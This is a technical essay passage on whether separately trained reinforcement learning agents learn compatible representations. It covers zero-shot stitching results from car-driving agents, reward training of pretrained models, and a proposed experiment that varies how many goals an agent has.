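Stitching one agent's encoder to another agent's controller is usually meant to save training. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) explains that covering every combination of visual style and task takes one agent per combination, while interchangeable parts require only one encoder per style and one controller per task. With four styles and six tasks, that is 10 parts instead of 24 agents. Stitching also tests whether two agents represent their surroundings in compatible ways.

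Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, trained agents to drive a simulated car from images. The agents differed in their random starting weights, the colour of the grass, the camera's distance or the driving task. To connect two agents, the researchers gave their encoders matching images, such as the same place on the track with green grass and with red grass. They used these pairs to fit an affine or orthogonal map from one encoder's vectors to the other's, without further training.

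| Encoder and controller | Score when joined directly | Score with a fitted map |
|---|---|---|
| Both trained on green grass | 175 | 822 |
| Both trained on red grass | 43 | 807 |
| Both trained on blue grass | 11 | 814 |
| Green grass, controller for rearranged commands | 106 | 846 |
| Distant camera, controller for green grass | 152 | 714 |

In the first three rows, the agents had the same task and scenery and differed only in their random starts. Their raw representations were incompatible, but with a fitted map between them, agents assembled from separately trained parts drove about as well as an agent trained in one piece. The representations were therefore approximately affinely equivalent, at least for the information the controller uses.

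A controller may need only a small part of what the encoder represents. If driving depends mainly on where the edges of the track are, a map fitted between two encoders' representations has to preserve only the few directions that encode those edges, and the representations could otherwise differ completely. An untrained encoder would be a useful comparison, because even random filters preserve much of an image, and a fitted map might recover enough of it to steer by.

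Stitching worked much less well in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where some combinations failed badly and pulled down the average. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that landing is so sensitive that a slight mismatch between the representations can throw the craft off course and cause a crash. If so, the score depends on how sensitive the task is as well as on how similar the agents are, and similar agents could still score badly on a sensitive task.

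An earlier method from the same group avoids fitting a map. *R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) describes each image by how similar its vector is to the vectors of a fixed set of reference images. The raw vectors for green and red grass occupied separate regions, but the similarities to the reference images matched almost one to one. So the same moments of driving seemed to resemble each other across the agents' representations. However, the controllers had to learn from these similarities during training, so the method changed the agents it compared. Using similarities also removes some differences between agents, such as rotations.

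The driving tasks in both studies had much in common, since agents with different speeds or command layouts all need information about where the track goes. As with Park's city models, learners with different tasks could converge because their tasks depended on the same facts. Neither study varied how many goals an agent had, so neither shows whether more goals would have made the agents more compatible.

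### Pretrained models adjusted by reward

Reinforcement learning often starts from a pretrained model. For example, developers typically pretrain language models on large collections of text and then reward them for solving problems or giving answers that people prefer. If two such models have similar representations afterwards, the similarity may come entirely from pretraining.

How well a trained system handles new levels can depend heavily on the model it starts from. In *Witness* (2026), reward training on a fixed set of levels improved a base model's performance on interactive puzzle games. In one game, the average number of levels completed rose from 1.19 to 6.44 by the tenth training step. The gains carried over to layouts the model had never trained on, and the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar layouts didn't grow with training. *Witness* concludes that more levels weren't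 needed and that the work could concentrate on varying the rules.

CoinRun agents trained from scratch on 100 levels did the opposite, completing nearly all of the familiar levels but only 63% of new ones. The games and the amounts of training differ too much for an exact comparison, but a likely explanation is that a pretrained model already has general ways of representing a puzzle and only has to learn from the reward how to use them. An agent trained from scratch has to build its representation from the reward alone, so the variety of levels matters much more. *Witness* reports only behaviour, so it can't show whether the model's representations changed.

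The overlap argument also suggests that two different pretrained models should stay further apart after reward training than after supervised fine-tuning on the same written solutions. In supervised fine-tuning, a language model learns to reproduce a given answer word by word. With a reward for correct results, the model writes its own answer and may earn the full reward for any working that leads to the right number. Because many more answers can earn the full reward, a model can succeed with fewer changes to what it already does.

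The principle predicts which representations each objective permits, but trained models may vary less than the objective allows. To test the prediction, one could take several different pretrained models and train one copy of each by reward and another on written solutions, until both reached the same accuracy. Comparing the alignment between models before and after this training would separate its effect from the similarity that pretraining had already produced. Repeating the experiment with one type of problem and then with many would show whether rewarding models on more types of problem makes their representations more similar, as the multitask hypothesis predicts.

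### An experiment that varies the number of goals

None of these studies varies the number of goals and compares the representations of separately trained agents. A direct test could use agents that navigate a simulated building from camera images. Some agents would learn to reach a single room, and others 5, 25 or 100 rooms on request. For each number, one set of agents would share all their destinations, and another would have none in common. Each condition would need many agents trained with different random seeds.

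Unlike supervised learners, reinforcement learning agents partly choose their own training data. An agent that always heads for the kitchen may never see the attic, while an agent with 100 destinations sees the whole building. Differences between their representations could then come from what they saw rather than how many goals they had. Starting every journey in a random room would reduce this problem. Researchers could also train a second group of agents on a shared set of recorded journeys, so that only the goals differed.

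The network should receive its destination only after the layer that the researchers compare. Otherwise the network could discard any information the current destination doesn't require, and the Gooder Regulator argument wouldn't apply. All agents should reach the same standard of success, and the comparison should use one fixed set of images and include untrained networks.

The multitask hypothesis predicts that agents with no shared destinations will develop more similar representations as their lists of destinations grow. The theorems on many goals support the weaker prediction that it should become possible to recover the building's layout from every agent. If a simple readout of the layout improved while CKA and the neighbour score stayed flat, more goals would be forcing the agents to encode the same information, but not to represent it in the same way.
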